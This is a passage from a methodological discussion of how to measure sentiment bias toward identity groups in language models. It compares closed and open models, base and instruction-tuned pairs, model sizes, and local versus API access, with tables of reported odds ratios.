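Groups of closed and open models do differ in other ways that can affect sentiment. QueerGen's three groups show how many.

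| | Masked | Open autoregressive | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2018–2019 | 2024–2025 | 2024–2025 |
| Parameters | 110 to 355 million | 4 to 671 billion | Not published |
| Further training | None | Instructions, with varying amounts of safety training | Instructions and safety |
| Input | Sentence with a blank | Written request and sentence | Written request and sentence |
| Access in the study | Downloaded | Mostly downloaded | API |

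The smallest autoregressive model with a known size has more than ten times as many parameters as the largest masked one, and the two sets of models were released about five years apart. Statistical adjustment cannot correct for these differences, because estimating the effect of architecture at a given size requires masked and autoregressive models of similar size, and this study has none.

A model accessed through an API can also be open. Sosto and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 671B through its developer's paid API to save time, although anyone can download the model. It had the strongest sentiment differences of all 14 models, so access through an API doesn't guarantee that a model treats identity groups evenly.

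Some of the best evidence against access as an explanation comes from older models such as the original GPT-3 (davinci), which is both closed and a base model. In the "We are" test, Hu and colleagues found ratios of 1.96 and 1.76 for it, close to the averages for the 56 models. Several open chat models, including Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (1.14 and 0.99), were about as neutral as GPT-4 with the long prompt. Both results fit the models' training better than their access level.

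Keeping a model closed could affect sentiment indirectly. It may lead the developer to spend more on safety training, because the company's name is attached to every answer, and it allows the company to fix problems for all users at once. A researcher who wants to test this should measure those practices, since some open developers follow them and some closed ones may not. Filters and hidden instructions can also change the answers, but a provider can add them to an open-weight model just as easily.

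Another problem is the small number of companies behind the closed models. QueerGen's four closed models come from OpenAI and Google, and the four in the photo study come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from one company share data, methods and policies, so each comparison has about two independent examples of a closed developer. That is too few to separate the effect of being closed from the effect of those two companies' practices.

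### Designs that isolate one factor

#### The same model before and after tuning

The best-known approach compares a base model with a further-trained version that has the same architecture, size and pretraining data. Hu and colleagues had nine such pairs in which both versions received the short prompt.

| Base model and tuned version | Positive "We are", base | Positive "We are", tuned | Negative "They are", base | Negative "They are", tuned |
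|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM and BLOOMZ, 560M | 1.60 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| BLOOM and BLOOMZ, 1.1B | 1.58 | 1.82 | 2.07 | 1.42 |
| BLOOM and BLOOMZ, 1.7B | 2.54 | 1.70 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
| BLOOM and BLOOMZ, 3B | 1.82 | 1.73 | 2.08 | 1.15 |
| OPT and OPT-IML, 1.3B | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| OPT and OPT-IML, 30B | 1.93 | 2.52 | 1.87 | 2.57 |
| Pythia and Dolly2.0, 3B | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.83 | 2.69 |
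| Pythia and Dolly2.0, 7B | 1.96 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| Pythia and Dolly2.0, 12B | 1.97 | 1.96 | 2.17 | 1.91 |

In the combined analysis, instruction tuning lowered the ratio for negative sentences by about a quarter and left the ratio for positive sentences unchanged. The reduction comes almost entirely from BLOOMZ, whose ratios for negative sentences were 42 percent lower than BLOOM's on average. The other five tuned models had ratios about 5 percent higher than their base models. These comparisons are good evidence that what the developers did to BLOOMZ reduced the gap, but weak evidence that instruction tuning does so in general.

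The tuning also changed the overall tone. When prompted with "We are", the 1.7B version of BLOOM wrote positive sentences 58 percent of the time and BLOOMZ 34 percent. A sentiment gap between groups can shrink because a model writes more neutral text about everyone, so it helps to report each group's average sentiment before and after tuning.

Chat models that can't handle the short prompt need a fourth measurement. Let $R$ be an odds ratio, $B$ the base model, $T$ the tuned one, $p$ the short prompt and $q$ the long one. A comparison of the base model on $p$ with the tuned model on $q$ mixes two effects:

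$$\frac{R(T,q)}{R(B,p)} = \frac{R(T,p)}{R(B,p)} \times \frac{R(T,q)}{R(T,p)}$$

On the right-hand side, the first fraction is the effect of tuning and the second is the effect of the prompt. For Gemma-7B, the ratio for negative sentences fell from 8.42 in the base model with the short prompt to 1.27 in the tuned model with the long one, and almost all of this improvement came from the prompt. The tuned model scored 8.66 with the short prompt, so tuning multiplied the ratio by 1.03 and the change of prompt multiplied it by 0.15.

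Testing the base model with the long prompt as well would show whether tuning has the same effect with both prompts. Hu and colleagues compared base models with preference-tuned ones but used a different prompt for each kind, so their comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the prompt.

It's also worth checking that the models are related. The study pairs OpenChat3.5-7B, one of the preference-tuned models, with Mixtral-8x7B, but OpenChat's developers built it on the much smaller Mistral-7B.

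#### Different sizes in one family

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so they are well suited to testing the effect of size. In order of size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the ratios for negative "They are" sentences were 2.85, 2.42, 1.79, 1.98, 1.85, 1.83, 2.10 and 2.17. The ratios fall at first and then rise slightly, but most of the differences are within the margin of error. Across 13 model families, Hu and colleagues found that the positive gap did not increase with size by an amount they considered meaningful, and that the negative gap increased very slightly.

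Models that share a name don't always share a design. DeepSeek made R1 8B by training another company's 8B model on answers from R1 671B, so the difference between the two R1 models that QueerGen tests can't be put down to size. The two GPT-4o models may also differ in more than size, but OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to check.

#### Masked and autoregressive twins

To isolate the effect of architecture, a researcher needs a masked and an autoregressive model of the same size, trained on the same data. The matched pairs in *Seq vs Seq* come close to this, and QueerGen's sentences would work with both types of model. The researcher should compare probability-weighted sentiment over the same list of words, because a written instruction would reintroduce the difference in prompts. The blank should come at the end of the sentence, so that both models predict it from the same words.

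This would show what the training objective contributes. It wouldn't explain the whole difference between BERT and GPT-4o, most of which may come from size, data and later training.

#### One open model, run locally and through an API

Running an open-weight model both locally and through an API shows how the API's serving setup changes the sentiment gap. If the weights are the same, any difference comes from the software, numerical precision, added instructions or filters. The comparison can also reveal that the API is serving a different model from the one it lists.

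The local copy has to use the same chat template, system prompt, temperature and length limit as the API, as far as the provider documents them. The researcher should run both versions twice. If the sentiment gap is 0.03 and 0.04 in the two local runs and 0.03 and 0.05 through the API, there is no visible difference between local and API access. Detecting a small difference takes many prompts. If each gap has a standard error of 0.01, the difference between two independent gaps has a standard error of about 0.014, and the test will often miss a serving effect smaller than 0.04. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt can detect smaller effects if their answers are similar.

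If serving changes the gap, the researcher can adjust the local settings one at a time until the results match. The researcher can't do this with a closed model, but a provider that hosts both kinds may serve them similarly. A large effect on the open model is therefore a reason to be cautious about the closed one.
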